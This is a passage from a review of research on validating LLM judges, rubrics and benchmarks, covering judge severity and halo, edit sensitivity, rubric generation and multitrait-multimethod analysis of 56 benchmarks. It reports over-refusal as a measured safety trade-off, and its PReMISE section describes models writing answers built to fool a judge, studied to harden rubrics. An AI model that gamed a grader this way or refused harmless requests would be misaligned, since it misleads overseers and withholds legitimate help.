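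Averaging repeated scores does little about severity. One or two runs were enough for a reliability of 0.80, but on three of the four ASAP sets the best judge came no closer to a trained rater than a second trained rater did. It works better to have people score a sample and then correct the judge by the average difference. With 100 essays scored by people, the typical error on the ENEM scale fell from 191 points to 160. The remaining error can still cause essays to wrongly pass or fail. At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays before correction. After correction, it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent.

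Halo is harder to measure, because scores for grammar and argument may rise together simply because good writers tend to be good at both. To separate the two explanations, Sunkavalli used an extension of the Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to find faulty test items. For essay n, judge j, competency i and repetition r, the model is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − αⱼ − δᵢ − ρᵣ − τₖ

The left side is the log odds of score k rather than the next score down. On the right, θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge and δ the difficulty of the competency, while ρ and τ adjust for the repetition and the step on the scale. The fitted model predicts a score for each competency, and the residual is the actual score minus the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument and the judge gives 160 for both, so both residuals are 40. If a judge's residuals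 keep rising and falling together across many essays, the essays' general quality cannot be the reason.

The average correlation between residuals was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Correlations between raw scores were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, but much of that reflects real differences in ability. Some of the residual correlation may also be real, because the statistical model gives each essay a single quality value, and two competencies can be related in ways that value doesn't capture.

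Sunkavalli had planned to compare this figure with the average for trained human raters on two of the ASAP sets, which was 0.148. The judges' figure was higher by slightly more than the margin of 0.10 fixed in advance, but it came from Portuguese essays, and the human figure came from English essays scored on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the same English essays on the same criteria, and fitted one model to judges and humans together. The result reversed, with the median judge showing less halo than either human rater on both sets. On the first set, the judges' median was 0.19 and the two humans had values of 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median was 0.37 and the human values were 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed more halo than the human with the higher value on either set.

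The human figures were only 0.00 to 0.26 when the model contained human scores alone. They probably rose because θ in the joint model mostly reflects the judges' scores, since judges outnumber people, so a person's own view of an essay now counts as halo. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved and admits that a result in the judges' favour might not have prompted the extra check.

Halo matters for a score like Model B's auditability, whose five items need not correlate. A judge with a strong halo would make their scores correlate, and an analyst might conclude that the items measure a single trait. In a test of six cheaper judges on ENEM essays, scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16.

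Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in every pair. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average ENEM score by 133 points, while moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. A school that switched versions between years would see its scores fall or rise sharply even if its pupils' writing had not changed. One of the twelve judges became unavailable during the study. To detect changes in severity, Sunkavalli recommends having each new version score the same essays as the old one. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, of 19 points, took about 100.

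### Whether a judge reacts to the right changes

Comparing judges with human graders shows how far apart they are, but not what the judges respond to. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this by editing the text. If an edit leaves the construct alone, a valid judge should keep its verdict. If a small edit changes the construct, the verdict should change. They measured both:

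S = probability of the same verdict after an edit that preserves the construct

R = probability of a different verdict after an edit that changes it

A judge that always returns the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0.

The construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Scope edits made a claim cover more, for example by changing "may improve forecasts in this river basin" to "may improve forecasts in all river basins". Strength edits made a claim firmer, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only formatting, word order or formality.

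Models from one family wrote the edits, models from another checked them, and models from other families judged them. Three people then labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. Chen and colleagues kept 116 scope edits, 130 strength edits and 96 control edits whose effect matched the majority's reading. They dropped two kinds of control edit, padding and elaboration, because the readers disagreed about whether these changed the claim. The test therefore does not measure model judges' well-known preference for longer text.

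Each of the seven judges gave a graded score, and Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off that turned it into a verdict. A judge can raise R by changing its verdict too readily, so they compared judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90. On average S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, which means the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that most human readers had recognised. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561.

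Sensitivity to scope edits averaged 0.383 and sensitivity to strength edits 0.262, a difference of 0.121. Resampling the original sentences gave an interval of 0.052 to 0.189. The difference was positive for all seven judges, although for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.003. Sensitivity to the two kinds of edit overlapped, however. Judges reacted to the removal of a hedge 21 per cent of the time and to the removal of a condition 38 per cent of the time. Both are strength edits, but judges reacted to the removal of a condition more often than to two of the four kinds of scope edit.

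Chen and colleagues also predict that pressure to be accurate will affect scope and strength in opposite directions. They state this effect in their abstract, but the body of the paper lists it as an experiment they have not run.

The low R is evidence about only one construct, and it depends partly on the strict requirement for S, since a judge might lower its score after an edit without crossing the cut-off. But the method is easy to apply to other rubrics. For Model A's helpfulness, a tester could change 30 days to 60 in a correct answer about returns and see whether the score falls, then turn the answer's bullet points into a paragraph and see whether the score stays the same.

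Chen and colleagues suggest that agreement with human labels had not exposed the problem because the labels themselves are partly predictable from surface features. They trained simple predictors on length, punctuation, formatting and similar features, and tested them on public sets that researchers use to validate judges. Given two answers, the predictors chose the one labelled as better 55 to 67 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The paper gives this range for five sets, but it covers only four, because the fifth contains no pairs. The highest figure, 67.4 per cent, was for the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. In RewardBench, whose builders had tried to remove the advantage of long answers, choosing the shorter answer matched the label 59.7 per cent of the time.

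Chen and colleagues propose reporting a label set's validation power, which is the agreement a human can reach minus the agreement a predictor can reach from surface features alone. If the difference is near zero, a judge's agreement with the labels is no evidence that it measures the construct. Predictable labels can still be correct. People may prefer longer answers because they are often more complete, and the study cannot separate that from a preference for length itself. The predictors were also trained on other labels from the same set, an advantage an off-the-shelf judge does not have.

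### Rubrics written by people and by models

Writing a good rubric for every prompt is slow, so developers often ask a model to do it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improves accuracy by an average of 27 per cent. The figure comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where it is a difference of 27 percentage points. With one judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 84.9 per cent, a relative improvement of 47 per cent.

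Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference. Annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions for each prompt without seeing the answers. Each judge then chose the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the annotators' rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
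| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges in this comparison did 22 to 28 points better with human rubrics than with their own. The pairs were deliberately hard, which is why DeepSeek did worse than chance without a rubric. In many, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap could be much smaller on ordinary pairs.

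The model-written rubrics tended to miss requirements that the prompt only implied. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that had assumed 3 per cent. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26 to 54 per cent of the human criteria, and 54 to 76 per cent of the criteria they generated matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinated, although some could be good criteria that the annotators did not think of.

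A poor rubric may make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. According to the survey, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on another set, JudgeBench, from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent. In RubricBench, by contrast, model-written rubrics helped all seven judges at least slightly. The effect evidently depends on the judge, the tasks and how the model writes the rubric, so a developer should compare results with and without the rubric.

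Even with the human rubrics, judges chose the wrong answer about 15 per cent of the time. Some marked an answer as failing an essential requirement but chose it anyway for its explanation, which raises the question of how to settle conflicts between criteria. Others marked both answers as meeting every criterion, then broke the tie with a criterion that wasn't in the rubric.

### Editing a rubric against human judgements

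PReMISE, a framework by Roy and colleagues, starts from 1,000 pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. A model lists 5 to 15 differences between the answers in each pair. PReMISE then groups similar differences, merges each group into one criterion, and keeps about 20 criteria. A judge scores answers on each criterion from 0 to 10.

A criterion can separate answers well without showing which is better. For example, most pairs of answers may differ in brevity, but people may prefer the shorter one only half the time. The first repair therefore keeps a criterion only if the answer that people preferred usually scores higher on it. This raised the judges' accuracy on new pairs from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent, which put PReMISE about level with the best existing method, at 68.7.

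The second repair targets answers written to exploit the rubric. One model reads a criterion and writes an answer that should score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. The judge scores the answer, and another model, which does not see the score, checks whether the answer is an exploit. The fool rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and that the checking model confirms as exploits. A repair model then analyzes the judge's mistakes and proposes edits, such as a list of things not to reward or a maximum score for answers with a particular fault. The program accepts an edit if it lowers the fool rate without reducing agreement between judges by more than a set amount.

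These edits lowered the fool rate, the share of attacks that worked, from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent, with almost no loss of agreement. When the checking model called an answer an exploit, a majority of three human annotators agreed only 72.7 per cent of the time.

The two headline improvements come from different versions of the rubric. The version with 68.6 per cent accuracy had a fool rate of 43.2 per cent, and the version with a fool rate of 36.0 per cent had 64.9 per cent accuracy. Another drawback is that selecting criteria by human preference will keep those that reward confidence and formatting if people prefer confident or well-formatted answers. Roy and colleagues exclude from their method rubrics for rules that should override preferences, such as safety limits, so it would suit Model A's helpfulness score better than a safety score.

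### Fixing the criteria before grading begins

A judge may apply a good rubric differently from one answer to the next. It might count a single example as "adequate support" in one essay and require three in another. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls this rubric execution drift and presents a system, RULERS, built to reduce it.

In the first step, a model turns the human rubric into a checklist with definitions, score boundaries and rules for evidence. The system then locks the checklist and uses it for every answer. In the second step, the judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program checks that the evidence follows the rules, for example that a quotation occurs in the answer. The system adds up the marks for each trait and divides the total by the maximum. Five items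 marked 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 6/10, which becomes 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and rounds to 3.

The last step adjusts for severity. The system fits a regression from the trait scores to the human scores, using up to 200 human-scored answers. It then stretches or compresses the results so that their distribution matches that of the human scores. Sunkavalli's corrections could only shift or rescale a judge's total, whereas this regression can also give the traits different weights.

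Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On ASAP 2.0, a collection of essays, GPT-4o-mini's kappa was 0.458 when it graded directly from the rubric and 0.708 with RULERS. Applying the same final adjustment to the direct grades raised their kappa only to 0.541, so the checklist and evidence seem to matter too. On a set of summaries, RULERS had a much smaller advantage over adjusted direct grades, at 0.398 against 0.366. With two Llama judges, another checklist method did better than RULERS on that set.

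Removing any one of the three steps lowered agreement on all four datasets, but many of these drops were small compared with their uncertainty. Without locking, for example, agreement on ASAP 2.0 fell from 0.708 to 0.677, and the second figure has a standard error of 0.045. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the whole system than for any single step.

Locking a bad rubric into a checklist repeats its faults in every score, because the checklist will probably leave out whatever the rubric leaves out. Checking a quotation shows that the words are in the text, but not that they justify the mark. Each new rubric or scoring scale also needs its own human-scored examples. The judges in these tests were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models, all much older than the best models of late 2026, so the gains may differ for current judges.

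### Testing criteria against plausible impostors

A plausible impostor is an answer or system that looks good but lacks the quality the rubric is meant to measure. For auditability, it might be a system whose long, tidy logs omit half of its actions. If that system passes the criterion "keeps detailed logs", the rubric's author should rewrite it to require that an outsider can match the logs to what the system did.

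Tkachenko and colleagues automate a version of this check. For each prompt, Rubricon collects five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, and drafts five rubrics. It measures how well a criterion c separates the two groups:

e(c) = pass rate of the strong model's answers − pass rate of the weak model's answers

The program keeps the draft with the highest average e and adds useful criteria from the others. Next, a model writes deliberately poor answers with faults the rubric may not cover. A reviewer model, which is given the task and the answer but not the rubric, lists the faults, and the program turns any new ones into criteria. The program also has a model write an answer that meets every criterion, then has a reviewer list what is still missing. Finally, it deletes any criterion with an e below −0.10 and any that another model flags as possible to satisfy with a weak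 or evasive answer.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the generated rubric by ranking eight new answers to each prompt with it and with an expert-written one. After two rounds, the rank correlation averaged 0.428 across four datasets, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method. The largest single improvement in the first round, from 0.362 to 0.388, came from adding criteria based on deliberately poor answers. Zhang and colleagues had found that sampling more rubrics or asking a model to refine them brought little or no gain. Rubricon may do better because it tests the criteria on actual answers.

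A correlation of 0.428 still leaves large differences from the expert rankings. On the hard pairs from RubricBench, Rubricon's rubrics agreed with the human preference 59.8 per cent of the time, even after Tkachenko and colleagues set aside pairs with nearly equal scores. That is half a percentage point above the next-best method, a difference well within the margin of error.

The method also assumes that the strong model's answers are better. If the strong model confidently calculates savings from an invented interest rate while the weak one asks for the missing rate, a criterion that rewards asking would have a negative e, and Rubricon might delete it. In the main experiments GPT-5.1 both supplied the strong answers and wrote the rubrics, so the criteria could miss the same things its answers miss. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubric. An expert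 could also write some of the impostors, especially for requirements that models tend to overlook.

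## Whether tests of the same concept agree

Tests of helpfulness should agree with one another (convergent evidence) and agree less with tests of other properties, such as auditability (discriminant evidence). Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned these expectations into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argued that every score combines a trait (the property a tester wants to measure) with a method of measuring it. Two scores may agree because they share the trait or the method, and a tester who has only one method can't tell which.

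### The matrix of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every set of scores with every other. Suppose that people and a model judge each score 40 models for helpfulness and auditability, with these invented results:

| | Helpfulness, people | Auditability, people | Helpfulness, judge | Auditability, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
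| Helpfulness, people | (0.85) | | | |
| Auditability, people | 0.25 | (0.80) | | |
| Helpfulness, judge | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Auditability, judge | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.70 | (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations across the 40 models. The procedure needs many models because, with only Models A and B, the correlation between helpfulness and auditability would be −1 simply because A scores higher on one and B on the other.

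Human and judge scores correlate at 0.60 on helpfulness and 0.55 on auditability. These correlations measure whether different methods agree about the same trait, so they should be well above zero. They should also exceed the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method, which are 0.20 here. Both conditions hold, and the scores look valid so far.

Agreement about a trait should also be stronger than the correlation between different traits scored by the same method. People's scores pass, since their ratings of helpfulness and auditability correlate only 0.25. The judge's scores fail, because they correlate 0.70. The judge's auditability score says more about the judge's own helpfulness score than about how auditable people find the model. This is a method effect, and halo in the judge could cause it. Campbell and Fiske gauge its size by comparing the 0.70 with the 0.20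 for the same two traits when different graders score them. (They also expect the pattern of correlations among traits to be the same under every method, but checking that takes at least three traits.)

Someone who had only the judge's scores might conclude that helpful models tend to be auditable. Campbell and Fiske describe how a similar mistake could arise in a study that used interviews and a checklist to measure people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses. In the interviews, the two attitudes correlated 0.64, which on its own would suggest a general attitude to authority. But the interview and checklist scores for attitude to the boss correlated −0.10.

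The methods also have to be substantially different. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, with reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) points out that a standard leaderboard tests one trait by one method, and proposes adding paraphrased prompts, translated prompts and prompts that give the model a persona. This would help, but agreement between a question and its paraphrase is closer to reliability than to validity.

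Two model judges may also be too similar. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' answers to a personality questionnaire with ratings of their behaviour. It treats human ratings of 300 responses as the main evidence and model judges' ratings of all 2,500 as secondary, because judges may share biases with the models they rate. Its matrix of traits and methods is a less demanding test because it compares the new questionnaire with an older one.

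### Correcting for unreliability

Measurement error weakens correlations, so two tests can look more distinct than they are. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

where r_xy is the observed correlation and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two tests. Suppose scores for helpfulness and politeness correlate 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. The corrected correlation is 0.60/√0.56, or about 0.80. The observed figure implies that the two scores share 36 per cent of their variance, and the corrected one 64 per cent. Two scores that looked distinct may hardly be.

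The corrected figure can be very uncertain. If the correlation of 0.60 came from 30 models, its 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.79. Dividing both ends by √0.56 gives 0.41 to 1.06. The data would then be consistent with either two moderately related properties or a single property under two names.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If one judge scores helpfulness and politeness in the same call, a misread answer affects both scores. The observed correlation is then too high, and the correction raises it further. The size of the correction also depends on how reliability is estimated. Rerunning a judge on the same answers measures the judge's consistency but doesn't capture the variation that comes from the choice of questions, so it overstates the test's reliability and makes the correction too small.

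Campbell and Fiske warned that low reliability in one test can make the method effect in another look larger than it is. In the example, correcting for unreliability raises the agreement between people and the judge on helpfulness from 0.60 to 0.69, and the correlation between the judge's two scores from 0.70 to 0.78. The method effect remains because the second correlation is still higher than the first.

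Campbell and Fiske compared raw correlations by eye. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead measure each combination of trait and method with several items, estimate the correlations without measurement error, and test whether the differences between them are statistically significant. They demonstrated this on 18,047 students, while comparable studies of AI often have only a few dozen models.

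Marsh and colleagues, following Campbell and Fiske, also treat the method as potentially worth measuring in itself. For example, a model's tendency to agree with the questioner is a source of error in a survey of its political opinions, but it is what a test of sycophancy should detect.

### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

Nobody designed the existing AI benchmarks as a matrix, so their methods do not correspond neatly to the traits. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the procedure to these benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. The models came from 31 families, and the open ones had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters.

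To decide which benchmarks should agree, they took a short phrase from each benchmark's paper describing what the benchmark measured, and grouped similar phrases under one "assigned concept". For example, they put a benchmark described as testing "safety discrimination capabilities" and another described as a "content safety dataset" under safety detection. For benchmarks from HELM, a large earlier collection, they used HELM's own categories where these existed. This gave four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias).

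The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four were saturated. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM's published results, mainly because models had not answered in the required format. One of these, bAbI, came with an instruction to reply with a single word, but 52 of its questions needed two-word answers, and 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues compared the two rankings of the models using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

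ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 when both benchmarks put the models in the same order, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

Capability benchmarks assigned to the same concept agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks did not. The average correlation within a concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. Among benchmarks for refusal, safety detection and bias, correlations were often near zero or negative. The top model on one bias benchmark may therefore be mediocre on another.

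Leaving out summarisation, which was distinct, capability benchmarks with different labels agreed as well, on average, as those with the same label (the difference was 0.00 to two decimal places). A high rank on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore little evidence that a model is strong at reasoning as distinct from knowledge.

Desai and colleagues also report that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, but the average difference in magnitude was only 0.04. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because one of the three benchmarks for unsafe behaviour, WMDP, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. WMDP scores also depend on how cautious a model is, because Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused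 666 of the 1,000 questions.

### One shared trait or two

Rankings use only total scores, so Desai and colleagues also analysed answers to individual questions on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two versions of the Rasch model. The first gave each language model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the second gave it a separate ability for each.

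They held back 20 per cent of the results and compared how well the two versions predicted that portion. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a version gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the version with two abilities predicts no better, one shared trait is enough to describe the pair.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from a second trait |
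|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

These results broadly support the rank correlations. Using separate traits helped more for two reasoning benchmarks than for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, so the labels seem to distinguish very little. But the gains are all small, and the Rasch model assumes that each benchmark measures only one thing. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is probably false for some benchmarks, and treat a poor result as a reason to look more closely.

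Refusal and over-refusal are the clearest case of two concepts whose scores diverge. Refusal benchmarks give credit for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks give credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused everything would therefore get full marks on the first and none on the second. Scores on the two had a correlation of −0.42, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

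The 0.062 gain may exaggerate how separate refusal and over-refusal are. A single tendency towards caution would raise one score and lower the other, and the version with one shared trait cannot represent an inverse relation. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour to avoid this problem, but do not describe doing the same for refusal and over-refusal. In either case, a developer who reports only refusal leaves out the other side of the trade-off, over-refusal.

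### Agreement that comes from the method

Some of the bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measure gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues found instead that the average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the same-group correlation averaged at most 0.28. A model's rank for gender bias therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

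They also tested the effect of scoring format, using benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers checked by exact match, and free answers graded by a model judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they merged the first two formats into one, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to −0.058 for concept.

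Desai and colleagues conclude that sharing a model judge predicts agreement better than sharing a concept. The design makes this hard to establish because concept and format overlap almost completely. In this group, judges graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and no others. The large coefficient may therefore partly reflect the difference between refusal and capability rather than the scoring format.

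The exception, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, is more informative. It ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal benchmarks, and its ranking correlated 0.50 with that of a benchmark of questions from the American law school entrance examination. But the analysis of individual answers favoured separate traits for that pair, with a gain of 0.030, and one benchmark is not much evidence. Desai and colleagues also rescored four benchmarks with a different judge. The format result was essentially unchanged, so it doesn't depend on the quirks of their default judge, though both judges could have the same bias.

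In a smaller study, *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) scored seven models on six aspects of reasoning, using four sets of questions. Correctness correlated 0.928 with consistency, which is how often a model repeats its answer over three attempts. These two scores share a method in another way, because the program calculated both from the same extracted final answers. A model whose answers are easy to extract may therefore do well on both. The two are also linked by definition, because a model that is always right is always consistent.

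At the other extreme, correctness was almost unrelated to "local logical coherence", with a correlation of −0.083. This is evidence that the coherence score measures something other than correctness, but it doesn't show that the score measures coherent reasoning. The score counts contradictions between neighbouring sentences, so a one-sentence answer gets the maximum score. Phi-2, the least accurate of the seven models, had the highest coherence score.

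### BBQ, a bias benchmark that ranks models like a reasoning benchmark

A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of other concepts. Campbell and Fiske's example is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated only 0.28 with one another on average, but they correlated 0.33 with parts of an ordinary intelligence test, even when the tasks were of different kinds. There was therefore little reason to think that social intelligence, as the test measured it, was a separate ability.

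BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, may have the same problem. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The choices are Maria, John and "not answerable", which is correct because the text doesn't include this information. A model may choose John because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Other BBQ questions include the answer in the text, so a model can get them right by reading carefully.

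Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy belongs with the reasoning benchmarks:

relabelling statistic = mean |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − mean |ρ| with other bias benchmarks

The bars mean that they ignored the sign of each correlation. A positive statistic favours the new label, and for BBQ accuracy it was 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.23. As a check, they applied the same test to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, with reasoning, knowledge and comprehension as the alternative labels. The statistics ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, so they kept OR-Bench's original label.

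DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, was closer to knowledge than to bias, with a statistic of 0.14. In this benchmark, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as education, race and gender. Its score falls if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may therefore score worse, which would explain why the correlation with knowledge is negative. This result deserves less confidence than the one for BBQ, because Desai and colleagues chose the hypothesis after seeing the same correlations, whereas the BBQ hypothesis came from an earlier study.

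Developers rely on BBQ more than on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found BBQ accuracy reported for three of the eleven model releases they examined from April 2025 to March 2026. For two of the three, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was the only bias benchmark reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, still has sections on BBQ, political even-handedness and election integrity.

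If BBQ accuracy is the only measure of bias, better reasoning can look like less bias. Suppose a new version of Model A misreads fewer questions, and its BBQ accuracy rises from 85 to 95 per cent. It might still write weaker job references for women than for men, which BBQ accuracy does not measure. A model can also lose accuracy without being biased, if its mistakes favour no group. BBQ has a separate bias score that takes account of whether mistakes follow stereotypes, so a developer should at least report both scores.

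Comparing BBQ with a second method of measuring bias would help more. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) presents a benchmark of realistic questions written to draw out biased answers about sex, religion and race. GPT-5 showed the least bias on it. If a developer ran both benchmarks on many models and the rankings agreed even among models of similar reasoning ability, that would be evidence that BBQ measures bias.

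The relabelling result does not prove that BBQ accuracy is invalid. The other bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so almost any test, including a good test of one kind of bias, would have a low average correlation with them. Models that reason better may actually be less biased, in which case a valid bias test would also correlate with reasoning. The strongest evidence against BBQ accuracy is the correlations together with the questions themselves, which a model can get wrong for reasons unrelated to bias.

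### What weak and strong agreement can mean

When two tests of a trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations: neither test works, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. Desai and colleagues concede that their results can't distinguish between these explanations, because papers that introduce benchmarks often don't define what the benchmarks measure. They compare some safety concepts to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. Safety can also depend on the task, the user and the standard applied.

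Their own groups contain plausible cases of one word with two legitimate meanings. Under privacy, one benchmark compares a model's ratings of how sensitive information is with people's ratings, while another counts how often the model reveals an email address. A model could do well at one and badly at the other without either test being faulty. Under bias, DecodingTrust-Fair penalises different predictions for different groups, while a benchmark of "difference awareness" rewards a model for treating groups differently when the context calls for it. (The instructions that Desai and colleagues list for the second benchmark tell models to ignore characteristics such as race, so its scores may partly reflect obedience.)

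Benchmark builders could settle some of these cases by writing down their definitions before comparing scores. If two tests share a detailed definition and still disagree, at least one is probably faulty. If they disagree only where their definitions differ, evaluators should report the scores under different names.

Noise is another possible cause of weak agreement. Even when two tests measure the same trait, their expected correlation is only √(r_xx × r_yy), where r_xx and r_yy are the tests' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.50, the expected correlation is also 0.50. Desai and colleagues did not correct their rank correlations for this. Many of their benchmarks had up to 1,000 questions and should be fairly reliable, unless the models' scores lie close together. Others were much smaller, such as their version of MATH, which had only 30 questions.

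Strong agreement among capability benchmarks could come from general ability. A model with 685 billion parameters will beat one with 0.5 billion at almost everything, so a sample containing both will produce high correlations between quite different skills. Someone choosing among leading models is comparing a much narrower range of ability, where reasoning and knowledge might be less strongly correlated. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis on models released before and after October 2024, and eight of the nine main results held in both groups. This makes it unlikely that old models caused the pattern, but both groups mixed weak models with strong ones.

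Desai and colleagues propose that future studies remove the effect of general ability. For two tests x and y and a measure of general ability g, the correlation that remains is

r_xy·g = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √[(1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)]

Suppose BBQ accuracy and a reasoning benchmark correlate 0.70, and each correlates 0.80 with a model's average score on other capability tests. After controlling for that average, the correlation between them is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.17, so BBQ accuracy would reflect general ability much more than reasoning in particular. If each correlated only 0.40 with the average, the controlled correlation would be 0.64. The case for a specific link with reasoning would then be much stronger, but BBQ accuracy would still look like a poor measure of bias.

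A measure of general ability can contain a method effect. Campbell and Fiske discuss tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each with verbal and pictorial questions. One analyst attributed 61 per cent of the systematic variance to a general factor and only 11.5 per cent to the difference between mechanical and electrical content. The general factor might have been practical experience, but all the questions were multiple-choice, so it might also have been skill at that format. Campbell and Fiske thought that finding out which it was would require more varied methods and less closely related traits.

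For language models, an evaluator could write the same questions on reasoning, bias and refusal in both multiple-choice and free-answer form, and have people and model judges grade the free answers. This would separate concept from format, which existing benchmarks do not. An experiment on a single model would test BBQ more directly. If giving the model more time to reason improves its BBQ accuracy but does not change how it treats men and women in job references, the gain in accuracy came from reasoning.

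Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 processors and published their scores. Checking a new benchmark takes far less processor time, because its builder can run it on some of the same models and use the published scores to see which existing tests it agrees with.

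## What underlying traits explain the scores

Correlations show which tests agree, but not why. One explanation is that a few latent traits influence many scores. A latent trait is an unobserved quantity that analysts infer from patterns of scores using a statistical model. They can use factor models, which usually start from total scores, or the related item response models, which start from answers to single questions.

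### Factor models

A factor model treats each score as a loading times a trait, plus error, like the formula for a reflective score in the first section. With two traits, a language model's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢ₁f₁ + λᵢ₂f₂ + eᵢ

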